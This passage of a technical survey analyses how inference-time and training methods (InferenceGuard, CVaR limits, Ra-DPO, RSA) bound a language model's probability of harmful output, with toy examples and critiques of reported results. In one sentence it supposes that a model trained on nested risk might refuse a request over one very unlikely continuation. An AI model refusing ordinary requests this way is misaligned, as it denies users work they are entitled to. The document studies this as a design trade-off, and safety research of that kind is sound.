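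The zero also depends on how cost is defined. If the costs are the per-token hazards from the previous section, an every-path budget of $d$ guarantees only that $P(H)\le d$. The hazards of 7308 and 7309 add up to the same total, so no budget can allow one and forbid the other.

Many implementations discount the cost at step $t$ by a factor of $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so the total understates harm that comes late. If the undiscounted cost of a harmful response is at least $c$, the limit on the mean gives only $P(H)\le d/(\gamma^T c)$. With $\gamma=0.999$, the 5% ceiling rises to 5.7% at 128 tokens and about 14% at 1,000.

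Negative costs do more damage. If totals can go as low as $-b$, the same argument applied to $C+b$ gives

$$P(H)\le\frac{d+b}{c+b}.$$

With $d=0.05$, $c=1$ and $b=1$, the ceiling is 52.5%. Under a running budget, harmless text with a negative cost can also offset the cost of a dangerous passage. A polite introduction with a cost of −20 and a dangerous recipe with a cost of 25 add up to 5, which is within a budget of 10.

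Both constraints have to hold for the prompt in question. As with hazards, a mean cost over many prompts bounds only the average $P(H)$ over those prompts.

### Three cost models for the four-digit code

In the toy example, the same two constraints can be useless or exact, depending on the cost model. The table compares three cost models, giving the expected total cost for the language model that draws digits uniformly and for the one that memorised the code 7309.

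| What the cost model charges | Total cost of 7309 | Expected total, uniform model | Expected total, memorised code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each digit judged in isolation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for the digit that completes the code | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.656 |
| 0.25 for each digit that extends a match from the start | 1 | 0.028 | 0.774 |

When the cost model scores digits in isolation, the budget never runs down, and both models satisfy both constraints with any budget, even zero. Only the premise about the cost of a harmful response fails, and testing it requires complete responses labelled harmful.

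If the cost model assigns a cost of 1 to completing the code, the expected total cost equals $P(H)$. Requiring every path to stay within a budget of 0.5 rules out only the 9 after 730.

Assigning a safety cost to partial matches gives an earlier warning but loses some accuracy. Markov's inequality now gives ceilings of 2.8% and 77%, against true values of 0.01% and 66%, because harmless strings such as 7312 also have a safety cost. If the budget applies to every path, a budget of 0.8 blocks only the code. Lowering it to 0.7 blocks the prefix 730, and therefore nine harmless strings as well as the code.

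### How InferenceGuard tracks the budget

The standard way to handle a constraint is a Lagrangian. The software adds $\lambda$ times the safety cost to the task cost and minimises the sum. If $\lambda$ is fixed, the software can choose a response that exceeds the safety budget, provided the response is helpful enough. For example, with $\lambda=5$ and a budget of 0.2, a response with a reward of 9 and a safety cost of 0.5 has a combined cost of $-9+2.5=-6.5$. A response with a reward of 6 and no safety cost has a combined cost of $-6$. The software picks the first, even though it is over budget.

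Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues point out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) that methods that steer a frozen model during decoding typically optimise one score, so developers have to ignore explicit safety constraints or express them as hand-tuned penalties. Their method keeps the Lagrangian approach and builds the constraint into the reward.

InferenceGuard, the method of Ji and colleagues, drops the price and tracks the remaining budget $z_t$, an idea from earlier work on reinforcement learning. It starts at $z_0=d$ and updates after each token:

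$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Later costs count for less, so dividing by $\gamma$ keeps the remaining budget in the same units as the next cost. With a starting budget of 0.8, no discount and the cost model that includes partial matches, writing 7309 reduces the remaining budget to 0.55, 0.3, 0.05 and then −0.2. If costs are non-negative, the budget can't become positive again once it reaches zero.

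The method then adds $z_t$ to the state and keeps the original task cost only while $z_t>0$. Once $z_t\le 0$, the task cost becomes infinite, or in practice a large number $n$. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary minimisation. Because the penalty applies at $z_t=0$, a response that uses exactly the whole budget $d$ counts as a violation, and a budget of $d=0$ is violated from the start. For a finite response, the software must also check the budget after the final token, or a violation caused by that token would go unpenalised.

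Ji and colleagues considered adding $z_t$ to two methods that steer the model token by token, and found that it did not help. Until the budget runs out, $z_t$ does not affect which token is chosen, and after that the method cannot go back and change earlier tokens. InferenceGuard therefore looks ahead in two ways.

One is a *critic*, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that takes as input the language model's internal activations and $z_t$. It predicts whether any budget will be left at the end of the response and what the final task cost will be. Ji and colleagues trained it on five responses per training prompt, all from the unmodified model. Its budget prediction is therefore for the model continuing by itself, although in use the search chooses the continuations. Working on activations, which they call the latent space, keeps the critic small and avoids computing gradients through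 the language model.

The other is a search over blocks of text. In the reported tests, the software sampled 128 continuations of 32 tokens, scored them, and extended the best quarter, up to 128 tokens in all. When the critic is used, it estimates the chance that a partial response will finish within budget. If that chance is above 50%, the response's score is its predicted task cost. Otherwise, its score is the penalty $n$. When the cost model can evaluate partial responses, the software can also check the actual remaining budget.

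If no candidate in a block passes, the software samples the block again and bans each token from the positions where it appeared in the failed candidates. In the tests it allowed two rounds of sampling per block. After the last round it keeps the best candidates, even if all of them are over budget.

The toy model shows why the second round can help. After 730, the model that memorised the code writes 9 with probability 0.9, so eight sampled candidates are all 9s 43% of the time. 9 is then banned at that position, so the next round has to produce a harmless digit.

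### What "almost surely safe" means

The paper's main theorem covers the minimisation problem with an infinite penalty. If an optimal policy exists and its expected cost is finite, that policy keeps the total safety cost within the budget almost surely. This is because responses that go over budget have infinite cost, so if the policy had a positive probability of producing them, its expected cost would be infinite.

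"Almost surely" means with probability one, so for responses of bounded length the guarantee holds for every response the policy can produce. The theorem bounds $P(H)$ only if we also assume that harmful responses have a safety cost greater than $d$.

Assuming a finite expected cost means assuming that a safe policy exists, i.e. that every prompt has at least one response within the budget. A short refusal will usually qualify if the cost model assigns it a low cost. However, the theorem covers every possible string of tokens, but a search can only choose among the strings it has sampled.

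Another assumption is that the critic's inputs are sufficient. A second theorem shows that an optimal policy based on activations is also optimal for the original text problem, among policies that can be written in terms of those activations. The theorem assumes that the activations and $z_t$ determine the costs and the next state. This is plausible in principle because the stored activations cover every earlier token, but a trained critic may still fail to extract the relevant information.

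A finite penalty $n$ can keep the optimal policy within budget, just as an infinite one does. Suppose task costs lie between 0 and $M$, some response fits the budget, and any response over budget has cost $n$. Appending a token is deterministic, so the optimal policy puts all its probability on the responses with the lowest cost. If $n>M$, every response within the budget has a lower cost than every response over it, so the optimal policy never goes over.

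A policy that is only roughly optimal gets a weaker result from Markov's inequality. If its expected cost including penalties is $A$, then

$$P(C\ge d)\le\frac{A}{n}.$$

With $A=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, at most 1% of responses exhaust the budget. Using this bound requires measuring $A$ for the actual search, because a large $n$ does not make the search better at finding safe responses.

The experiments also depart from the assumption that costs are non-negative. Several reported average safety costs are below zero, so the cost model does assign negative costs to some text. Enforcing $z_t>0$ after every token still keeps the final total within budget, but negative costs from harmless text can offset the cost of dangerous text that comes later.

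### The measured safety rates

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of prompts with 3,400 test items, many of them requests for harmful help. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, both small and old by now: Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which had been safety-trained. They set the budget to 10 and the discount factor to 0.999. The *safety rate* is the share of responses with a cumulative cost of at most 10.

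With the critic, the safety rate was 91.04% on Alpaca and 100% on Beaver, compared with 29.47% and 75.89% without any intervention. These figures come from the paper's February 2025 version; the journal version is *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026).

The Alpaca results include several simpler methods. In the table, "price" means a Lagrangian with $\lambda=5$, and the "budget rule" applies the penalty when the budget runs out.

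| Method on Alpaca-7B | Average reward | Average cost | Safety rate | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.47% | 1.1 |
| Best of 500 responses, price | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.17% | 145 |
| Best of 500 responses, budget rule | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.74% | 145 |
| Block search with 128 candidates, budget rule | 8.29 | 0.64 | 58.89% | 39 |
| Token-by-token search with the cost model | 0.19 | −2.21 | 81.6% | 78 |
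| InferenceGuard without critic | 7.08 | −0.63 | 88.14% | 65 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.04% | 71 |

Choosing the best of 500 responses with a penalty on cost gave a lower average cost than InferenceGuard did, but nearly half of the chosen responses went over budget. Doubling the penalty raised the safety rate only to 54.01%. These results show how the two constraints differ in practice, although the average cost and the cumulative cost are probably on different scales. If they were on the same scale, then for unmodified Alpaca to average 1.33 while 70% of its responses had costs above 10, the rest would have to average below −19.

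Token-by-token search with the cost model shows that a method can easily reach a high safety rate without producing useful responses. Its reward is near zero, and the printed examples are mostly rambling fragments that don't answer the prompt.

The theorem guarantees that 100% of responses stay within the safety budget, but with Alpaca 91.04% did. Errors in the cost model about what is harmful cannot explain the difference, because the same cost model guided the search and graded the results.

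Much of the shortfall probably comes from a lack of safe candidates. Under the budget rule, software that chooses among 500 complete responses should pick one within budget whenever one exists, so a rate of 65.74% means that for about a third of the prompts, none of Alpaca's 500 samples was within budget. If each sample had even a 1% chance of being within budget, all 500 would exceed it less than 1% of the time.

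The size and method of the search also matter. Block search and InferenceGuard without the critic used the same number of candidates and the same block length, but their rates were 58.89% and 88.14%, respectively. The main listed difference is InferenceGuard's second round with banned tokens. So on many prompts a safe continuation existed, but ordinary sampling did not produce it. Banning tokens may reduce fluency, as one of InferenceGuard's printed refusals contains the phrase "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality".

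The critic added another three percentage points. It can reject a prefix that had a safe ending or keep one that had none. These mistakes may account for some of the failures, but the paper does not separate them from failures of the search.

Beaver was an easier case. Its safety training makes refusals common, so the search usually has a safe candidate, and choosing among 200 complete responses with the budget rule was enough to reach 97.76%.

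Neither rate is an estimate of $1-P(H)$. Ji and colleagues set the budget at 10 without establishing that harmful responses cost more than 10, and no separate judge graded the responses. The results count a harmful response as safe if the cost model scores it too low, and a search makes the system more likely to output such a response. Suppose that every response the model writes to some prompt is harmful, and that the cost model wrongly passes 1% of them. With one sample, the system outputs a wrongly passed response 1% of the time. With 128 independent samples, there is a 72% chance that at least one is wrongly passed, and the search selects a passed response over the rejected ones.

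Ji and colleagues did not test the method against jailbreaks, which they leave to future work. The method is also slow, taking 39 to 71 seconds per response compared with about one second without it. Because the search keeps many candidates until the end, a chat product can't show the user any text before the search finishes, and so loses the advantage that made developers choose token-level limits.

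The software could close the gap between the theorem and the safety rate simply by returning a fixed refusal that costs less than $d$ whenever no candidate fits the budget. Every response would then be within budget, however poor the critic and the search, and the safety rate would be 100% even for Alpaca. The probability of harm would depend entirely on how often the software returns a harmful response that the cost model scored below the budget.

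## Limiting tail risk at every token

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to training methods that constrain only the expected harmfulness of a model's outputs, because safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average. To address rare cases, designers can instead limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of harmfulness, which is its average over the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction of outputs.

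A *static* risk measure applies CVaR once, to the total cost of the response. A *nested* risk measure applies it at every token, to the risk values of the possible next prefixes. The two can give very different values for the same $\varepsilon$, so keeping one below a given limit does not guarantee that the other is below it.

### Applying CVaR once or at every token

Suppose that a finished response has a cost of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. Static CVaR puts all the finished responses together and averages the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction. If harmful responses make up only part of that fraction, the average is $P(H)/\varepsilon$, and if they fill it, the average is 1:

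$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\mathbf 1\{H\})=\min\big(1,\ P(H)/\varepsilon\big).$$

For yes-or-no harm, static CVaR is therefore $P(H)$ on another scale. A limit $d$ below 1 ensures $P(H)\le\varepsilon d$, so a limit of 0.2 at $\varepsilon=5\%$ caps the probability of a harmful response at 1%. Static CVaR adds information only when harms vary in severity.

Nested CVaR starts from the finished responses and works backwards through the tree. Let $N_T=\mathbf 1\{H\}$ be the value of a finished response. The value of a shorter prefix is the CVaR of the values one token later:

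$$N_{t-1}=\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon\big(N_t\mid x,y_{<t}\big),$$

where the randomness is the model's draw of token $t$. The value at the prompt, $N_0$, is the nested CVaR.

In the toy example, with $\varepsilon=10\%$, the model that draws digits uniformly has a nested CVaR of 1 at the prompt and a static CVaR of $0.0001/0.1=0.001$. After 730, the worst tenth of the possible next digits is the 9 alone, so the nested CVaR at that prefix is 1. After 73, the worst tenth is the 0, which leads to 730, so the value is again 1. The same holds for each shorter prefix, back to the prompt.

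The model that memorised the code also has a nested CVaR of 1, so at this level the measure is the same for both models, although $P(H)$ is 66% for this model and 0.01% for the uniform one. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 20% lowers the uniform model's nested CVaR to $(0.1/0.2)^4$, or about 0.06, and leaves the other model's at 1.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, describe a planner in almost the same position. It faces a loss of 5 that occurs only after four successive steps, each with a 10% chance, so the loss has a probability of 0.01% from the start. Using nested CVaR at the 10% level, the planner accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid it, even though its other options have much better typical outcomes. A language model trained this way might refuse a request because of one very unlikely continuation.

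Static and nested CVaR both equal the mean cost when $\varepsilon=100\%$, and both approach the worst possible cost as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

### Time consistency

People use nested measures because a ranking made with a static measure can reverse later, whatever happens in between. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) gives an example that amounts to two tosses of one coin. The coin lands heads with probability 40% or 60%, but nobody knows which, and the risk of a bet is the higher of the two expected costs. The bet costs 100 if the tosses differ and nothing if they match.

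After a first toss of heads, the bet costs 100 if the next toss is tails, which has a chance of at most 60%, so the risk is 60. The risk is also 60 after a first toss of tails. Before the first toss, the chance that the two tosses will differ is $2\times0.4\times0.6=48\%$ for either coin, so the risk is 48. The bet is therefore better than a certain cost of 50 before the first toss but worse after it, whichever way the coin lands. The reversal happens because the worst-case coin after heads is different from the worst-case coin after tails, while the calculation at the start has to use the same coin throughout.

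A set of risk measures, one for each point in time, is *time consistent* if a cost that is at least as risky as another at every node of the next step is also at least as risky now. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (Jiang and Powell, 2017) cites a proof by Ruszczyński that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has the nested form. In the coin example, both later nodes have a risk of 60, so the nested risk at the start is also 60, and the certain cost of 50 is less risky both at the start and at the later nodes.

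Static CVaR has the same weakness. Gagne and Dayan describe a planner who receives 2 with probability 90% and otherwise chooses between a safe option and a gamble. The safe option gives 0, while the gamble gives 1 with probability 90% and loses 2 with probability 10%. At the start, the planner prefers to gamble if it faces the choice, because the worst tenth of all outcomes then averages 0.7 instead of 0. But if the planner reaches the choice and recomputes CVaR, it prefers the safe option, because the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is a loss of 2.

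A chat system that recomputed static CVaR at every prefix could likewise start a response and later break it off. Stopping may be harmless, but the CVaR calculated for the prompt was based on the model continuing, so it no longer describes the system.

One remedy is to keep the static measure and adjust its level at each step. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the level rises from 10% at the start to 100% at the choice, because the runs that reach the choice already make up the whole worst tenth. In the four-digit code example, the uniform model writes a 7 first with probability 10%, so the level also rises to 100% after the 7. The CVaR is then the plain mean, 0.001, which equals the static CVaR at the prompt. Nested CVaR instead takes the worst tenth again at every digit.

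### What a nested limit implies about harm

Suppose that the nested CVaR for some prompt is at most $d$. The average over the worst part of a distribution is never below the average over all of it, so at every prefix

$$N_{t-1}\ \ge\ E\big[N_t\mid x,y_{<t}\big].$$

This makes $N_t$ a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Applying the inequality at every step from the prompt to the finished response gives

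$$P(H)=E[N_T]\ \le\ N_0\ \le\ d.$$

If each finished response has a safety cost $C$ instead of a value of 0 or 1, the same argument gives $E[C]\le d$. Markov's inequality then bounds $P(H)$, as it does for a budget on the mean.

The proof works for any one-step measure that never falls below the mean. Jiang and Powell describe a common choice, a weighted average of the mean and a tail measure, which does not depend on the tail alone. With equal weights on the mean and the 10% CVaR, the value for the uniform model falls from 1 to $0.55^4$, about 0.09.

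Limiting value-at-risk (VaR) at every token, which Jiang and Powell also allow, does not bound the probability of a harmful response, $P(H)$. If every token has a hazard of 9%, the 10% VaR is zero at each step, because the next token has at least a 90% chance of being harmless. The nested VaR is therefore zero too, but $P(H)$ is 31% after four tokens.

For CVaR, the ceiling of $d$ is much higher than it needs to be, because the proof ignores $\varepsilon$. A closer look at a single step gives

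$$P(H)\ \le\ 1-(1-d)^{\varepsilon}.$$

To prove this, let $g(n)=1-(1-n)^\varepsilon$, a convex function with $g(0)=0$ and $g(1)=1$. Consider one step at which the next value has a VaR of $q$ and a CVaR of $c$, with $q$ below 1. Outside the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction the next value is at most $q$, and inside it the average is $c$. Since $g$ is convex, its mean is largest if every value in the tail is either $q$ or 1, which puts a probability of $a=\varepsilon(c-q)/(1-q)$ on the value 1. Hence

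$$1-E[g(N_t)]\ \ge\ (1-a)(1-q)^\varepsilon\ \ge\ (1-c)^\varepsilon .$$

The second inequality is Bernoulli's, $r^\varepsilon\le 1-\varepsilon(1-r)$, with $r=(1-c)/(1-q)$. (If $q=1$ then $c=1$, and there is nothing to prove.) The expected value of $g$ therefore never rises from one token to the next. At the end of the response, $g$ is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, so $P(H)\le g(N_0)\le g(d)$.

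With $\varepsilon=5\%$, a nested limit of 0.5 thus caps $P(H)$ at 3.4% instead of 50%. A static limit of 0.5 would cap it at 2.5%. So a nested limit is somewhat useful if the model can meet it.

The *entropic risk measure* avoids the choice between static and nested altogether. It is

$$\frac1\theta\ln E\big[e^{\theta C}\big],$$

where a larger $\theta$ gives high costs more weight. When one such measure sits inside another, the outer exponential cancels the inner logarithm, so the nested value equals the static one. For yes-or-no harm, a limit of $d$ means that

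$$P(H)\ \le\ \frac{e^{\theta d}-1}{e^{\theta}-1}.$$

With $\theta=5$, this measure is about 0.003 for the uniform model and 0.92 for the model that memorised the code, so it does distinguish them.

### Which of the two is stricter

Iancu and colleagues show that repeating CVaR at every step neither always overestimates nor always underestimates the static value. Nested measures have a reputation for caution because each step takes the tail of values that are already tails. Managers who talked to Iancu and colleagues suspected that such measures would be overly conservative, as they seem to be for the four-digit code.

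An underestimate is easy to construct. Let $\varepsilon=10\%$, and suppose that 5% of first steps lead to certain harm and the other 95% lead to a 6% chance of harm. Then

$$P(H)=0.05+0.95\times0.06=10.7\%.$$

Harmful responses fill the worst tenth, so the static CVaR is 1. The nested CVaR is calculated backward from the second step, where the CVaR is 1 if harm is certain and $0.06/0.1=0.6$ otherwise. Half of the worst tenth of first steps has the value 1 and the other half has the value 0.6, so the nested CVaR is 0.8. The model would therefore meet a limit of 0.8 on the nested CVaR but exceed the same limit on the static CVaR.

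Nested CVaR is lower than static CVaR because its second step averages the worst tenth of responses within each branch separately, which includes some harmless responses in the 95% branch. Static CVaR ranks responses from both branches together, so its tail contains only harmful ones.

For yes-or-no harm, there is a limit to how far the nested CVaR can fall below the static CVaR. If $P(H)$ is at least $\varepsilon$, so that the static CVaR is 1, the tighter bound above implies that the nested CVaR is at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{1/\varepsilon}$, which is never below 0.63. There is no similar limit to how far the nested CVaR can exceed the static CVaR. In the toy example, the nested CVaR is 1 and the static CVaR is 0.001.

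A designer can also use one measure at the first step and another at the last. The table shows several combinations for the example above and for one with graded costs. In the graded example, half of the first steps always lead to a cost of 0.6. The other half lead to a cost of 1 with probability 6% and to no cost otherwise.

| First step | Last step | Yes-or-no harm | Graded cost |
|---|---|---|---|
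| Static CVaR of the whole | – | 1 | 0.72 |
| CVaR | CVaR | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| CVaR | mean | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| mean | CVaR | 0.62 | 0.6 |
| CVaR | worst case | 1 | 1 |
| worst case | CVaR | 1 | 0.6 |

Iancu and colleagues prove that using the mean at one of the steps always gives a lower bound on the static value. Using the worst case at the last step gives an upper bound. Using the worst case at the first step and CVaR at the last can fall below the static value, as in the graded example, where it gives 0.6 and the static value is 0.72. For yes-or-no harm, this order gives an upper bound, because static CVaR then depends only on $P(H)$, which cannot exceed the probability of harm in the worst branch.

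The upper bound is rarely useful for text. Unless a sampling rule such as top-K removes unlikely tokens, a language model gives nearly every token some probability, so the worst case is 1 wherever one more token could complete the harm. For CVaR, a less drastic option is the tightest nested upper bound, which Iancu and colleagues report from a companion paper. It is a nested CVaR that becomes stricter at later steps.

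### Nested CVaR over a long response

To see what happens over hundreds of tokens, suppose that the hazard is $h$ after every harmless prefix and that harm is permanent. Let $M_k$ be the nested CVaR of a still-harmless text with $k$ tokens left to write. The next token makes the text harmful with probability $h$, which gives a value of 1. Otherwise the value is $M_{k-1}$. If $h\le\varepsilon$, harmful tokens fill a share $h/\varepsilon$ of the tail, so

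$$M_k=\frac h\varepsilon+\Big(1-\frac h\varepsilon\Big)M_{k-1},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 1-M_k=\Big(1-\frac h\varepsilon\Big)(1-M_{k-1}).$$

With no tokens left, $M_0=0$. The nested CVaR for the whole response is therefore

$$M_T=1-\Big(1-\frac h\varepsilon\Big)^T.$$

This is the formula for $P(H)$ with the hazard multiplied by $1/\varepsilon$. If the hazard is above $\varepsilon$, the nested CVaR is 1 even for a single token. The table uses $h=0.001\%$ and $\varepsilon=5\%$.

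| Horizon (tokens) | $P(H)$ | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13% | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| 500 | 0.50% | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.199 | 0.181 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1 | 0.865 |

The nested value is slightly lower than the static one in every row. Whether nesting exaggerates the risk depends less on the number of tokens than on how the risk is spread across them. Here every token carries the same small risk, and the two measures nearly agree. With the four-digit code, the model reaches the harmful outcome only through a series of unlikely tokens, and nesting gives each of them extra weight.

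The constant-hazard model also shows that the bound $1-(1-d)^\varepsilon$ cannot be tightened without more information. A nested CVaR of 0.865 gives a bound of 9.5%, which matches the true probability to the precision shown.

Real models do not have a constant hazard, and nested values are difficult to estimate from samples. Jiang and Powell point out that each estimate relies on an imperfect estimate for the following step, so errors compound. The calculation also depends on rare events, which ordinary sampling mostly misses. Their algorithm samples the risky cases more often, but without further structure it handles only fairly small problems, and the tree of responses to a single prompt is enormous.

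### Training a model on nested risk

Two training methods from the same group use nested risk measures with language models. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ra-DPO. It extends direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one people preferred. Later that year, Zhang and colleagues added a separate safety cost in Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA).

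They argue for token-level risk because common training methods evaluate only the finished response, although the model produces it token by token, and optimise averages instead of tails. Nested measures account for both the token-by-token process and the tails. They are also more practical, because the value of a prefix depends only on the values one step later. Static measures are easier to interpret, but the best policy for one may depend on how the system reached its present state.

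That last objection is weak for text. The state is the whole prefix, which contains the full history, so a policy that depends on history is just an ordinary language model.

A model can also be trained directly on static CVaR. Liu and colleagues sample several responses to each prompt and score each whole response by its reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference model. They apply CVaR once to these scores, so the risk does not compound over tokens. The level $\varepsilon$ is an input to the model, so a user can ask for more or less caution without retraining. But the method maximises CVaR instead of holding it to a limit, and it averages over prompts, so it guarantees nothing about a particular prompt.

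### Where the randomness is

Both methods start from the same recursion. For costs, it reads

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=C(s_t,a_t)+\Phi\big(V(s_{t+1})\big),\qquad V(s_t)=E_{a_t\sim\pi}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $s_t$ is the prefix, $a_t$ is the next token, $C$ is the cost and $\Phi$ is a risk measure such as CVaR.

In many control problems, an action has an uncertain result, and $\Phi$ measures the risk in that result. In text generation, only the choice of token is random, so once $s_t$ and $a_t$ are known, $V(s_{t+1})$ is a fixed number. The CVaR of a fixed number is that number, so $\Phi$ has no effect. As written, the recursion therefore takes a plain average over the tokens and computes the expected cost, which is 0.0001 for the uniform toy model.

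Despite the printed recursion, the group probably intends $\Phi$ to apply to the model's random choice of each token. In an appendix on Ra-DPO, they expand the recursion with $\Phi$ around the random choices at every later step, and they apply $\Phi$ to the draw of the next token when they derive the training loss. This reading gives true nesting, and the toy model's value is then 1 at the 10% level. Anyone who builds a limit from the printed recursion first has to settle which reading to use, because the two differ by a factor of 10,000.

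To control harm, $\Phi$ also has to average the highest costs. In RSA, Zhang and colleagues require $\Phi$ to be concave, which suits a reward, where low values are bad. The concave version of CVaR averages the lowest values. Applied to a cost, it would average the costs of the safest continuations and fall below the mean, so the proof that $P(H)\le d$ would no longer hold.

The derivation of the training loss has a related problem. It replaces $-\Phi(X)$ with $\Phi(-X)$, which is equal if $\Phi$ is the mean but can differ if $\Phi$ is CVaR. For example, suppose $X$ is 10 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. At $\varepsilon=10\%$, $-\mathrm{CVaR}(X)$ is $-10$ but $\mathrm{CVaR}(-X)$ is 0.

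### What the training loss measures

The part of the loss that contains $\Phi$ is the *sequential risk ratio*:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi_{z\sim\pi_0}\!\left(\ln\frac{\pi_0(z\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(z\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training. In Ra-DPO, $\pi_0$ is the reference model, and in RSA it is a model already trained to be helpful. If $\Phi$ is the mean, each term is a KL divergence with the average taken under $\pi_0$. The sum runs over the prefixes of a response in the training data. No term contains the risk value of a later step, so the sum itself is not nested.

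The ratio measures how far the model has drifted from $\pi_0$, regardless of whether that drift is harmful. Suppose $\pi_0$ draws digits uniformly, and training makes one model memorise the secret code 7309 and another memorise the harmless number 1234, with the same probabilities. With CVaR at the 10% level, each matching prefix contributes about 2.2 for both models.

Under this ratio, even a safety improvement can count as drift. If training cuts the probability of a dangerous token from 1% to 0.01%, the logarithm for that token is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The CVaR formula in the Ra-DPO paper averages the highest values, so this token is in the tail. If the probability rises from 0.01% to 1% instead, the logarithm is about −4.6, and the token is at the opposite end of the distribution. Other parts of the loss still reward the model for preferring safer responses, but $\Phi$ does not emphasize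 rare harmful tokens.

In theory, RSA has a safety threshold, $d_t$. Each update may choose only among policies whose estimated cost plus a divergence penalty is at most $d_t$. According to a theorem, the resulting policies keep their cost within $d_t$. If that cost were the nested CVaR of harm for each prompt, computed over the correct tail, the bounds on $P(H)$ above would apply.

The practical version, RSA(P), does not enforce the threshold. Doing so would mean adjusting the Lagrange multiplier, the price on the safety cost, while the model trains. Zhang and colleagues avoid this because noisy evaluations of text make the adjustments unstable. They train one model for helpfulness, then train it further for safety with a fixed multiplier that they choose to be larger than the optimal one. Finally they average the weights of the two models:

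$$\text{final weights}=q\times\text{helpful model}+(1-q)\times\text{safety-trained model}.$$

The mixing ratio $q$ controls the trade-off between helpfulness and safety, but it has no fixed relation to $d$. Choosing one of the two models at random for each response would make $P(H)$ the weighted average of their probabilities. Averaging the models' weights does not give this result, because the output probabilities do not change in proportion to the weights. Even if the safety-trained model met a limit, the averaged model might not, and the procedure does not check whether it does.

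### What the tests measured

Zhang and colleagues used Ra-DPO to train GPT-2 Large and two Pythia models, all small and old by now. They measured drift from the reference model and *reward accuracy*, which is how often the trained model ranks the preferred response of a pair above the other, but they did not test harm. Ra-DPO generally matched or beat earlier methods on accuracy with less drift. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-DPO "may not be fully effective" for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity, because it is meant to protect the reference model's abilities. For safety, they recommend adding risk measures to methods that model cost and reward separately, as RSA does.

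The group used RSA to train Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs of responses, then tested the model on 83 red-team prompts, written by people to provoke unsafe responses. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, scored the results. RSA combined helpfulness and harmlessness better than Safe RLHF, the method behind the Beaver models, and SACPO, a similar stepwise method that constrains only average cost. Its harmlessness scores also varied less within each category of harm.

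Zhang and colleagues take the narrower spread as evidence that RSA suppresses rare, severe harm. But the spread is across prompts, while nested CVaR is about the possible continuations of one prompt. The 83 prompts are also too few to reveal a rare failure. Testing the claim would require drawing many responses to each prompt and comparing the tails.

The other safety test used R-Judge, a benchmark of conversations that cover 27 risk scenarios, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model. *Recall* is the share of unsafe cases the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe cases it does not flag. The F1 score combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are unsafe.

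| Method | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.0% | 39.7% | 56.0% |
| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 72.5% | 36.5% | 60.3% |
| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% | 62.5% |
| RSA, entropic | 91.0% | 30.8% | 68.7% |
| RSA, CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% | 68.8% |

Zhang and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of whether a model stays safe over a long conversation, but they discuss the results in terms of detection and false alarms. Those terms, like recall and specificity, describe a classifier. The figures therefore seem to measure how well each model recognises unsafe conversations. A model can recognise them and still write harmful responses, so the figures don't estimate $P(H)$.

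The models are weak even as classifiers. The CVaR version of RSA misses 19% of the unsafe cases and raises a false alarm on 51% of the safe ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 200 unsafe and 214 safe cases. Flagging every case in such a set would give an F1 score of 65.1%, which is higher than the scores of the base model, Ra-DPO and SACPO, and less than four points below RSA's. The average of recall and specificity is more informative, because flagging everything gives only 50%. On that measure, the CVaR version of RSA reaches 65%, compared with 61% for the entropic version, 53% for SACPO and 52% for the base model.

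## Limiting departure from a safer model at every token

A developer who cannot score harm reliably can instead choose a reference model that rarely produces harmful responses and keep the deployed model close to it. Limits on the divergence at each token add up to a limit on the divergence over the whole response. The probability of a harmful response that this total allows depends on the divergence measure and on $q$, the reference model's probability of a harmful response.

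### How the caps add up

Under either model, the probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models is therefore a sum:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Now average over the responses that the deployed model $\pi$ writes. After any given prefix, the average of the term at position $t$ is the KL divergence $D_t$ at that prefix, so

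$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t\Big].$$

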